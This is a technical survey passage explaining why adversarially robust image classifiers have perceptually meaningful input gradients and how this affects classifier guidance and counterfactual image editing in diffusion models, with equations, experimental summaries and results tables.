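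$$\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{on}} f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|\nabla_x^{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2$$

The training images lie on the manifold, so the classifier's output must change along it to distinguish the classes. Reducing the on-manifold part of the gradient therefore eventually raises the classification error. Training can reduce the off-manifold part without raising the error on these images, so it should remove off-manifold sensitivity first. Accuracy should fall once the penalty is strong enough to reduce on-manifold sensitivity too.

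Adversarial training has no explicit gradient penalty, but it seems to have much the same effect as one. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained only on unaltered images and penalized the sum of the absolute values of the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the input image. With smooth activation functions, this came close to state-of-the-art robustness.

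The other argument concerns a linear model $f(x)=w^\top x$, whose input gradient is its weight vector $w$. The counterpart of the gradient penalty is weight decay, which adds $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to the error. Fitting a training image $x_i$ changes $w$ only along $x_i$, and weight decay shrinks any part of $w$ that the images don't affect, so the best weights are a combination of the training images, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. If all the images lie in a linear subspace, then $w$ does too, and changing an image in a direction perpendicular to that subspace doesn't affect the output. For instance, if one corner pixel is black in every training image, its weight ends up at zero. Without weight decay, it would keep its random starting value, which an attacker could exploit.

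Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a similar result for a simple nonlinear network. The data lie in a flat subspace that leaves out $\ell$ of the $d$ input directions, and the network has $m$ hidden units, $k$ of which are active at a given data point. Ordinary training never updates the first-layer weights in the $\ell$ missing directions. With high probability, the gradient's off-subspace part therefore has a length of at least

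$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

This is about 0.47 when half the units are active and 90% of the directions lie off the subspace. Under further assumptions, a small change in one fixed off-subspace direction flips the label of any data point. Weight decay with coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the leftover weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each of $T$ training steps, where $\eta$ is the step size, so an upper bound on the off-subspace gradient shrinks by a factor of $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$. With $\eta\lambda=0.001$, 5,000 steps reduce the bound to less than 1% of its starting value.

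It is unclear how far this carries over to real image classifiers. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. People usually train ordinary image classifiers with some weight decay, yet the gradients still look like noise. One likely reason is that the weights of a deep network are not its input gradient, so shrinking them doesn't penalize the gradient directly. Another is that real images vary a little in nearly every direction. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions capture 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. The remaining 5% is spread over more than 2,800 directions, where a classifier can use many faint patterns to predict the label.

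*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses a setting in which images contain sparse features that are robust to attack and dense features that are fragile. It proves that ordinary training mainly learns the fragile features, while adversarial training strengthens the robust ones and suppresses the fragile ones. The toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues also had robust and fragile features, but this proof follows a network's training process.

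The most recent theory comes from Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. For certain error functions, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on how far the output can move within the attacker's limit. When that limit is small and applies to each pixel separately, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, $\|\nabla f\|_1$. Lunk and colleagues study a close relative of adversarial training in two-layer networks for two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow while the attack size and the weight decay shrink at matched rates. The trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible error and, among all such classifiers, minimizes

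$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,p(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

where $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large a network's weights must be to represent $f$. A penalty on absolute values favours gradients with few nonzero entries, which would explain why robust classifiers' gradient maps are often sparse.

This makes part of the first argument rigorous, since robust training selects a classifier with small gradients from among equally accurate ones. But the proof assumes that images have positive density everywhere, so there is no thin manifold to move off. The preference for sparsity also depends on the attack. If the attacker's limit is Euclidean, as in the adversarial training of Srinivas and colleagues, training penalizes the gradient's Euclidean length, which doesn't favour sparse gradients. Even when gradients are sparse, they aren't necessarily meaningful. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge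 that they have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and these later results don't provide one for deep networks trained on photographs.

### What the experiments found

The evidence for that step is therefore experimental. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with three methods (gradient-norm regularization, randomized smoothing and adversarial training), each at many strengths and with ten random seeds. They estimated the tangent space at each image with an autoencoder, a network that compressed the image to 128 numbers and reconstructed it. They moved images a fixed distance in random directions on or off the estimated manifold and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

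All three methods gave the same pattern, which Srinivas and colleagues divide into three regimes:

- Weak robustness: with little or no robust training, the classifier is accurate but responds more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: as training gets stronger, the response to off-manifold changes falls below the response to on-manifold changes, which stays roughly constant. Accuracy remains high.
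- Excessive robustness: beyond some point, the response to on-manifold changes falls too, and accuracy drops steeply with it.

The first argument predicts the drop in the third regime. However, the test for off-manifold robustness is fairly lenient. It compares responses to on-manifold and off-manifold steps of equal length, and a random gradient would give equal responses on average. A gradient therefore passes if its on-manifold part is larger than expected by chance, even if most of its squared length lies off the manifold. With 128 tangent directions and 2,944 others, an even split of squared length would require the mean squared response to on-manifold steps to be 23 times that to off-manifold steps.

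In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) separately measured how closely the gradients of ordinary face classifiers align with the image manifold. They defined the manifold as the set of images that a generative network can produce, and computed the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the classifier's error and its projection onto the tangent space. A random vector in $d$ dimensions has a cosine of about $\sqrt{k/d}$ with a $k$-dimensional tangent space, and the classifiers' gradients had only slightly higher cosines. So ordinary gradients are mostly off-manifold by this measure too. However, Smith and colleagues point out that alignment with a generator's manifold differs from alignment with the signal.

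Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment by comparing each classifier's gradients with the score from a diffusion model. They used LPIPS, which measures how similar two images look by comparing the activations they produce in AlexNet, and which agrees well with human judgments. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the Bayes-aligned regime and then fell. It also rose with robustness for publicly available robust classifiers on full-size ImageNet. On ImageNet-64, which uses 64 by 64 pixel images, they also trained excessively robust classifiers, and both similarity and accuracy eventually fell.

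In a last experiment, Srinivas and colleagues tested the signal-distractor split directly. They placed a letter "A" at random above or below each handwritten digit, so that it revealed nothing about the label, and then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary classifier was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This supports the idea that robust classifiers ignore distractors, but an identical letter in every image is much easier to ignore than a varied background.

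### Does the similarity measure reward class evidence?

Theorem 2 concerns the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, whereas the similarity measure uses the score, the gradient of $\log p(x\mid y)$. Srinivas and colleagues used the score as a stand-in because nobody has the ideal classifier's gradient, and because both lie on the same data manifold. But the ideal gradient is the score minus the weighted average of class scores, and subtracting this average removes the distractor. Because the score still contains the distractor, a gradient that redraws the background along with the object could match the score better than the ideal classifier's gradient would.

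The main CIFAR-10 results measure class evidence even less directly, because Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten classes and compared the sum with the score of an unconditional diffusion model. They report the same pattern when they compare a single class's gradient with a conditional score. This agreement makes the peak more credible, but it also suggests that the measure responds largely to features the classes share, such as edges and smooth surfaces.

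The comparison also uses gradients of logits, which the classifier's predictions do not determine. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves all class probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla_x g(x)$ to every logit's gradient. In principle, choosing a $g$ whose gradient resembles the score of natural images could produce excellent alignment without changing any prediction.

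Classifier guidance avoids this ambiguity because it follows the gradient of a log-probability, where any function added to all the logits cancels. For the same reason, well-aligned logit gradients don't guarantee a well-aligned guidance signal. A better comparison for judging alignment would be the gradient of a diffusion model's implicit classifier, which Ganz and colleagues used as a training target.

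### The energy-based explanation

Another explanation treats the classifier as a generative model. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed interpreting a classifier's logits $f_y(x)$ as a joint density over images and labels:

$$p(x,y) = \frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the density sum to one. Bayes' rule then recovers the usual class probabilities, so the interpretation doesn't change any prediction. Because $Z$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of a logit is the score of the classifier's implicit density for images of that class. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that input gradients look meaningful to the extent that this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

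One experiment compared four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. One version used score matching, which trains the logit gradients toward the score of the real data. Another used anti-score-matching, which is meant to worsen the implicit density. Gradient ascent from noise generated images for each version, and an independent classifier checked whether they belonged to the intended class.

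| Training | Accuracy on test images (%) | Generated images assigned to the intended class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Gradient-norm regularization | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The results mostly fit the hypothesis. None of the images looked realistic, but those from the last two versions were smoother and less noisy. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher implicit density than real ones. Surprisingly, gradient-norm regularization did better than score matching although it doesn't train the density, and Srinivas and Fleuret didn't explain why.

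They also used gradients from each version to choose the least relevant pixels of an image, replaced these pixels with the image's average value, and tested the ordinary network on the result. It stayed more accurate with gradients from the score-matched or gradient-regularized networks than with its own. So a second network's gradients can help identify which pixels an ordinary network can do without, though the test doesn't cover what to draw in those pixels.

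Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, applied the same idea to adversarial training. They define an energy for an image with a label, $E(x,y)=-f_y(x)$, and one for the image alone, $E(x)=-\log\sum_k \exp f_k(x)$. Low energy corresponds to high density, and the standard classification error is the difference between the two:

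$$-\log p(y\mid x) = E(x,y) - E(x)$$

In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks moved images to nearby points where the energy $E(x,y)$ was higher, and each training update lowered the energy at those points. Repeating this makes the energy low and flat around real images. An ordinary classifier's energy was steep around the photographs they plotted and lowest elsewhere, so moving downhill led away from natural images. Random noise during training should have a similar but weaker effect, because most random directions raise the energy only slightly. They found that classifiers trained with strong noise did produce recognizable cars, birds and ships, while those trained with weak noise didn't.

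Theorem 1 describes the gradient at an image that is already on the manifold, while an energy that is lowest near real images would also explain why many steps of ascent can move a rough starting image toward them. However, adding a shared function to every logit changes $E(x,y)$ without changing the classification error, so adversarial training's objective doesn't require $E(x,y)$ to match the density of real images. Zhu and colleagues call the good energy function a by-product. The two accounts are therefore better seen as complementary, since the geometric account explains why off-manifold sensitivity disappears and the energy account describes a density that could make the remaining gradient useful for generation.

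*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses the density view to explain a limit of gradient penalties. Penalizing the gradient for one class smooths only the density tied to it, so the classifier may still rely on fragile features specific to that class. The paper proposes smoothing the overall density of images instead.

The energy view also separates image quality from class evidence. Zhu and colleagues found that $E(x)$ did not improve consistently during adversarial training, and that ignoring it during generation, by following the gradient of the logit instead of the log-probability, gave better pictures. But the logit's gradient reflects what makes images in general likely under the classifier's implicit density, as well as what distinguishes one class from another.

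The distinction also helps explain why Salvatore and colleagues found that robust classifiers confidently accepted images of noise, since $p(y\mid x)$ can be high even where $p(x)$ is tiny. On ImageNet, too, only the classes with the lowest-dimensional sets of accepted images began to show recognizable textures and object parts. In classifier guidance, the diffusion model supplies the missing $p(x)$, so the classifier's gradient doesn't have to produce a natural image by itself, but it does have to point in a useful direction at the images the sampler visits.

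## Why does guidance by an ordinary classifier add adversarial noise?

Guidance by an ordinary classifier can go wrong in two separate ways. First, the sampler works on noisy images but the classifier was trained on clean ones, so its gradient on a noisy image may be uninformative. Second, even on a clean image, the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest may be adversarial, made up of many changes too faint for a person to notice. Applying the classifier to a denoised estimate of the image largely fixes the noise mismatch but does much less about adversarial directions.

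### Noise mismatch

In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier on SportBalls, a synthetic set of 64 by 64 pixel images that each show one of four sports balls on a white background. The classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images but only 26.7% of images with diffusion noise, about what guessing would give. An identical network trained on noisy images was right on 64.1% of them, a good result given that the noisiest third show no visible structure.

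In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, with a classifier for the label "female". The classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noising steps, but stayed high when it received the denoised estimate instead.

Noise can also make a classifier overconfident. The guidance gradient for class $y$, written in terms of the logits $f_j$, is

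$$\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x f_y(x) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x f_j(x)$$

If the classifier gives class $y$ a probability near one, the sum is almost equal to $\nabla_x f_y(x)$, so the two terms nearly cancel. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports that this happens too early with off-the-shelf classifiers, so the remaining sampling steps run almost without guidance. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) gives such classifiers the denoised estimate partly to bring their confidence closer to their accuracy during sampling.

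### Adversarial directions on clean images

Noise mismatch isn't the only problem, because guidance can fail even when the classifier is applied to the denoised estimate. In *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used a ResNet-50 trained on clean photographs to guide an ImageNet diffusion model toward the class "indigo bird", and computed the classifier's error on the denoised estimate at every step. The error fell to a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird. The guidance had lowered the error as intended, but the classifier was confident about an image that didn't show the class.

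They also tested classifiers without the diffusion model, following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background toward "cock" or "goldfinch". A noise-trained classifier and an adversarially trained one both produced something that resembled the bird, but the ordinary ResNet-50 did not. This fits the result from Augustin and colleagues, in which guidance by an ordinary classifier, a Swin transformer, hardly changed the photographs even with the denoised estimate.

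A linear example shows how a gradient can contain the right feature and still be mostly noise. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 dimensions. Suppose the score is a weighted sum in which one direction carries a meaningful feature, such as a ladybug's spots, and has weight 1. Each of the other 196,607 directions is meaningless and has weight 0.01. The gradient is the list of weights, and its length is

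$$\sqrt{1^2 + 196{,}607\times 0.01^2} = \sqrt{20.66} \approx 4.5$$

A step along the gradient moves the image in each direction in proportion to that direction's weight. Each direction raises the score by its movement times its weight, so its contribution is proportional to its squared weight. The meaningful direction accounts for $1/20.66$ of the gain, or about 5%, and the meaningless ones account for the rest.

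Suppose the score must rise by 10 before the classifier changes its answer. Changing only the spots would require moving the image by 10 in that direction. Following the gradient raises the score by the same amount while moving the spots by only 0.48 and each of the other directions by about 0.005. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, 0.005 is less than one of the 256 brightness levels, and a person would probably see no difference.

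The 95% figure depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With 20 meaningful directions instead of one, the meaningless directions would supply only about half of the gain. With one meaningful direction and weights of 0.001 on the meaningless ones, the meaningless ones would supply about 16%. Robust training seems to shrink the weights on meaningless directions, since it removes off-manifold sensitivity first.

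### Why the denoiser doesn't erase the changes

A diffusion model removes noise, so one might expect it to remove these faint changes too. How much it removes depends on when in the sampling process guidance adds them. Suppose that natural images vary along some direction like a Gaussian with variance $v$. The best possible denoiser then multiplies any change to the noisy image along that direction by

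$$k = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,v}{\bar\alpha_t v + 1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

The classifier's gradient picks up the same factor on its way back from the denoised estimate to $x_t$.

In the linear example, suppose the meaningful feature has variance 1 and each meaningless direction has variance $v=0.0004$, a standard deviation of 0.02. When signal and noise are equally strong ($\bar\alpha_t=0.5$), $k$ is 0.71 for the feature and 0.0006 for the other directions. The denoiser can't separate a faint pattern from this much noise, so it removes both, and the meaningless directions contribute only about 0.001% of the score gained by a guidance step. At the last noise level of a common schedule, where $1-\bar\alpha_t=0.0001$, $k$ is 1.00 for the feature and 0.80 for the other directions, which now contribute 93% of the gain. The denoiser keeps most faint detail at this level because the image has almost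 no noise left, and removing such detail would also remove the fine texture of real photographs.

With a perfect denoiser and very small steps, the finished image would still mainly show the meaningful feature, because guidance steps shrink along with the noise. Real samplers are more prone to adversarial noise because the diffusion network only approximates the best denoiser and was trained to remove random noise, not patterns selected by a classifier's gradient. The gradient also passes through this network, so it can favour changes that the network doesn't remove. The sampler then adds new guidance at every step, often at a scale well above that given by Bayes' rule.

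*NatADiff* (2025) exploits this weakness to generate images that fool classifiers. It adds a classifier's gradient to diffusion sampling, and its success rate rises with the strength of the guidance.

### Does ordinary training leave the gradient arbitrary?

Kawar, Ganz and Elad, in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argue that a classifier can be so sensitive to meaningless directions because cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, does not constrain its gradients. They cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret, repeated in an appendix, that two networks can have the same loss on every input but arbitrarily different gradients. The proof adds one function $g(x)$ to every logit, which changes the logits' gradients but not the loss.

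The proof is correct for the gradients of logits, but guidance uses the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x)$, where $g$ cancels. The appendix's proof shows that the error $-\log p(y\mid x)$ is the same for both networks at every image and for every label. Its gradient is therefore also the same, as Srinivas and Fleuret state explicitly, so this construction can't show that guidance gradients are arbitrary.

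*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the difference on a VGG19 network that was altered without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities also stayed the same, but those computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of its content.

The same cancellation undermines part of Kawar and colleagues' case for adversarial training, which is that changing the gradients would change the attacks used in training and therefore the training error. Those attacks follow the gradient of the error, which does not change when $g$ is added to every logit. The altered network would therefore face the same attacks and have the same adversarial training error.

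A weaker version of the claim holds, because training only makes the error small on average over the training images and doesn't fix its value everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of adding a small, rapid ripple, $\epsilon\sin(m x_1)$, to the error, where $x_1$ is one pixel value. This changes the error by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, a change of at most 0.001 in the error can change its slope by 10.

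The data manifold leaves room for a simpler change. Let $u(x)$ be a coordinate that is zero on every natural image and grows as the image moves off the manifold. Adding $c\,u(x)$ to the logit of class $y$ alone doesn't affect any prediction on a natural image, yet it adds

$$c\,\big(1-p(y\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_x u(x)$$

to the guidance gradient. Training on natural images can't detect this term, however large $c$ is. Adversarial training can, because an attacker who moves the image along $u$ changes the classifier's answer. It is less effective against the ripple, which changes even the worst-case error by no more than $\epsilon$. So adversarial training does constrain the gradient, but mainly by penalizing slopes that continue far enough to change the output.

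Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that unless the true label is always certain, there are classifiers whose probabilities come arbitrarily close to the true ones while the error in their guidance gradient stays large or even grows without limit. Their proof uses ripples in the classifier's probabilities. In a numerical example with 50 dimensions and two classes, they multiplied the true probability of the target class by $1+\delta_n\sin(nx_1)$ wherever it was below 0.7.

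With $\delta_n=1/n$, raising $n$ from 10 to 1,000 cut the average divergence between the true and altered probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002. The mean squared error of the guidance gradient stayed at about 0.34 throughout. With $\delta_n=1/\sqrt n$ the divergence also fell, but the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

The problem goes away when the classifier is smooth enough. Sahu and colleagues prove that if its first and second derivatives stay within certain limits, a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ keeps the mean squared gradient error below roughly $d\varepsilon/\sigma_t^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise, ignoring logarithmic factors and the rarity of the class. They also prove that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved. This offers limited reassurance for images, because the bound grows with the number of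 pixel values and they acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet some of the conditions.

These results show that training permits gradients that are mostly off-manifold, but not that it produces them. Ordinary classifiers aren't designed with ripples, and the evidence that their gradients are mostly off-manifold comes from experiments like those in the previous section. The theory does explain why high accuracy doesn't guarantee useful guidance.

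Training on noisy images provides some of the missing smoothness. Shen and colleagues prove that if an error function never exceeds $C$ in size, its average over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ has a slope of at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma_t}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

A classifier trained on noisy images approximates such an average, so noise training helps with adversarial directions as well as with noise mismatch. However, the limit on the slope rises from about $1.6C$ at $\sigma_t=0.5$ to $80C$ at $\sigma_t=0.01$, so the protection is weakest at the end of sampling, when faint changes also get past the denoiser most easily.

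### Measuring the stability of guidance

The two studies by Vaeth and colleagues examine how close an ordinary classifier can come to a noise-trained one if the sampler handles the ordinary classifier's gradients more carefully. Both call the noise-trained classifier "robust", meaning robust to Gaussian noise. Neither study trained or tested its classifiers against adversarial attacks.

*GradCheck* measures stability as the cosine between the guidance vectors at successive sampling steps. The noise-trained classifier had a high and fairly constant cosine. The ordinary classifier's cosine was close to zero for most of sampling, as it would be for random directions in a high-dimensional space. Using the denoised estimate raised the ordinary classifier's cosine, especially toward the end of sampling, when it came close to the noise-trained classifier's.

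The researchers then added Adam, an algorithm used to train neural networks that averages successive gradients and divides the average by their recent size. The table shows results for 64 generated images of the class "baseball". Accuracy is the share of these images that the guiding classifier assigned to that class. FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance to 64 real baseball images (lower is better).

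| Gradient treatment | Ordinary: FID | Ordinary: accuracy (%) | Noise-trained: FID | Noise-trained: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126.5 | 15.6 | 26.6 | 96.9 |
| Denoised estimate | 103.3 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 81.3 |
| Adam | 127.5 | 15.6 | 26.6 | 92.2 |
| Both | 24.3 | 85.9 | 34.5 | 78.1 |

With both treatments, the ordinary classifier produced images about as close to real baseballs, measured by FID, as those from the untreated noise-trained classifier, although FID is unreliable with so few images. Its accuracy was still 11 percentage points lower. The treatments made the noise-trained classifier worse, which the researchers attribute to oversmoothing gradients that were already useful.

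The Adam row shows that the stability measure can be misleading, because Adam alone made successive guidance vectors more similar without improving the images. The increase in similarity comes partly from Adam's averaging. A moving average that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step gives successive vectors a cosine of about 0.9 even if the gradients going into it are random.

The 2025 study uses a different measure. Vaeth and colleagues added the same noise pattern to an image at two adjacent noise levels and compared how much the gradient of the classifier's output $f$ changed with how much the image changed:

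$$S_g = \frac{\|\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|_2}{\|x_t-x_{t-1}\|_2}$$

A low value means that the gradient changes gradually. On CelebA, the denoised estimate greatly reduced $S_g$ for the ordinary classifier, but not to the level of the noise-trained one. Replacing each gradient $g$ with an exponential moving average closed most of the remaining gap:

$$\bar g \leftarrow 0.99\,\bar g + 0.01\,g$$

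The average matched the noise-trained classifier's stability particularly well in the less noisy half of the process. Adam did worse here because it divides by the recent size of the gradients, which magnified the differences between steps.

The average starts at zero, and the researchers deliberately left out the usual correction for this. With a constant gradient, the average would reach about 10% of full strength after 10 of the 400 steps and 63% after 100. So it both smooths the guidance and delays it until the denoised estimate is clearer.

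They then used the treated gradients to generate images. The main measure was a class-specific FID, which compares the generated images only with real images of the target class:

- CelebA: without any treatment, the ordinary classifier's guidance pushed the images so far off course that sampling failed. With the denoised estimate and the moving average, the class-specific FID was 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier achieved at any guidance scale tested.
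- SportBalls, now with three kinds of ball: the two treatments reduced the class-specific FID from 155.2 without guidance to 18.5. The share of images that the classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 29.6% to 91.1%.
- CelebA-HQ, with face photographs of 256 by 256 pixels: more than 99% of 1,024 generated images received the label "female". The class-specific FID fell by 7.5 points, while the FID against the whole dataset rose by 5.1.

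The SportBalls result is good evidence that an ordinary classifier's gradient contains usable class features, because faint noise alone couldn't make the images look so much more like real baseballs. But these tasks are easy. They involve only two or three classes, and a diffusion model that starts from pure noise has to draw some ball or face anyway, so a slight push early on may be enough to decide which one. The sampler has much less freedom when it edits a photograph toward one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The accuracy figures also come from the guiding classifier, so adversarial changes would raise them too.

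A moving average removes variation from step to step, so it should help when noise makes the gradients unstable. But an adversarial direction can stay the same at every step, and averaging would not remove it. In the linear example, the classifier's gradient is the same at every image. If the sampler applied that gradient directly, it would be perfectly stable by both measures, even though 95% of the increase it produces in the classifier's score comes from meaningless directions.

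## What changes when the guiding classifier is itself robust?

A robust guiding classifier improves images generated from noise only slightly, but it helps much more when a diffusion model edits a photograph. The main generation experiment used a diffusion model that already took the class label as an input, so the classifier had little to add. In editing, all the information about the new class has to come from the classifier, and an ordinary classifier mostly makes changes nobody can see. However, robust classifiers are less accurate, so few people use them.

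### Generating images from noise

A standard robust classifier suffers from noise mismatch just as an ordinary one does, because its training covers clean photographs and slightly attacked versions of them. For *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad therefore trained a new classifier that also takes the noise level as an input. Training repeats four steps:

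1. Pick a photograph and a random noise level, and add that much Gaussian noise.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven steps of projected gradient descent, keeping the total change within a Euclidean distance of 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image, with the photograph's original label.

Stopping the attack early matters because a full attack on a heavily noised image would overwhelm the classifier at the start of training. At that stage it misclassifies most images even without an attack, so it trains mainly on unattacked ones, and the attacks get harder as it improves. Early stopping probably also means the noisiest images are rarely attacked, since even a well-trained classifier gets most of them wrong.

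Training a classifier on noisy images gives it some protection against adversarial perturbations. This protection is weakest at the end of sampling, where there is little noise, so adversarial training should help most there. When signal and noise are equally strong, the noise moves the image by about 0.7 along any given direction, which is more than the attack's limit of 0.5. At the last noise level of a common schedule, it moves the image by only about 0.01 in each direction, far below that limit.

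Kawar and colleagues generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with Dhariwal and Nichol's class-conditional diffusion model, at 128 by 128 pixels. They compared their classifier with Dhariwal and Nichol's released classifier, which has the same architecture and had already been trained on noisy images. They ran each classifier at the guidance scale that gave it the best FID, 1 for the robust one and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall again measures variety.

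| Measure | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Ordinary guidance lowers FID by 2.94, and making the classifier robust lowers it by only another 0.12. The precision and recall figures are harder to interpret, because a larger guidance scale always raises precision and lowers recall. At equal scales, the robust classifier was at least as good on both. At a scale of 1, for example, its precision was 0.82 against 0.80, and its recall was 0.56 against 0.53. So robustness slightly improves the trade-off between quality and variety.

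Some of this small gain could come from other differences in training, since the researchers trained the robust classifier themselves but used a pretrained ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 they trained both, with the same architecture. The best FID was 7.58 with the robust classifier, 7.62 with the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance. These differences are so small that they could easily be due to chance.

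FID is also a weak measure here because it relies on the features of a classifier network. Guidance by an ordinary classifier may partly act as an attack on that network, which would improve the score without improving the picture. Kawar and colleagues therefore also showed people 200 pairs of images, one guided by each classifier, and asked which was more realistic and better matched the class name. Both images in a pair were generated from the same starting noise and for the same class. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% favoured the ordinary classifier's and the rest expressed no preference.

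Among people who chose a side, about 55% preferred the robust classifier's image and 45% the ordinary one's. The robust classifier's image won 123 pairs, lost 63 and tied 14. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance, so people seem to prefer the robust classifier's images. But in 70% of the pairs, neither image won more than 80% of the votes cast for a side, which suggests that the differences were often subtle. In a few cases the ordinary classifier's image was clearly better, mostly because of its lighting, colour or focus.

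### Editing photographs

Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations (DVCE), by Augustin and colleagues, is a better test of the classifier than class-conditional generation because its diffusion model has no class labels and the starting photograph shows a different class from the target. When the explained classifier is robust, DVCE follows that classifier's gradient directly, without a second classifier.

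Let $x_{\text{orig}}$ be the photograph, $\hat x_0$ the denoised estimate and $d$ the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values. At each step, Augustin and colleagues compute

$$g = C_c\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)\|_2} \;-\; C_d\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t}d(x_{\text{orig}},\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla_{x_t}d(x_{\text{orig}},\hat x_0)\|_2}$$

and draw the next image from

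$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+\Sigma\,\|\mu\|_2\,g,\ \Sigma\big)$$

The first term of $g$ pushes the image toward the target class, and the second pulls it back toward the photograph. Dividing each gradient by its own length leaves only its direction, so the constants $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$ alone set the relative strength of the two terms. The factor $\|\mu\|_2$ scales both terms to the norm of the image the diffusion model predicts.

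Without this normalization, the strength of the push would differ between classifiers and fade as the classifier became confident. Augustin and colleagues show the effect with Blended Diffusion, an earlier editing method that uses fixed, unnormalized weights. They adapted it to change the whole image instead of a masked region. Across six settings of its weights, the robust classifier's confidence that an edited keeshond was a chow ranged from 7% to 99%. DVCE reached about 100% with the same constants it used for every other image. The drawbacks of normalization are that the push no longer fades once the classifier is confident, and that the sampler no longer follows the density $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^s$ behind ordinary classifier guidance.

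It may seem odd that the pull is stronger than the push. The explanation lies in how the two spread over the image. The gradient of $d$ with respect to the denoised estimate has the same size at every pixel value that differs from the photograph, so the pull is spread evenly. A class gradient concentrated on part of the image is stronger there. If it covers a fraction $f$ of the pixel values evenly, the push exceeds the pull on those values when

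$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt f} > 0.15, \quad\text{that is, when } f < \tfrac{4}{9}$$

So a class gradient that covers less than about 44% of the image can change the object while the pull restores the background. This calculation ignores the effect of passing both gradients back through the diffusion network, but it shows why the method tends to make local changes.

The starting point also limits how much can change. Augustin and colleagues tried starting a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the noising process. They chose halfway, based on looking at examples, as a compromise between staying close to the photograph and leaving room to add features of the new class.

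### Robust and ordinary guidance on the same photograph

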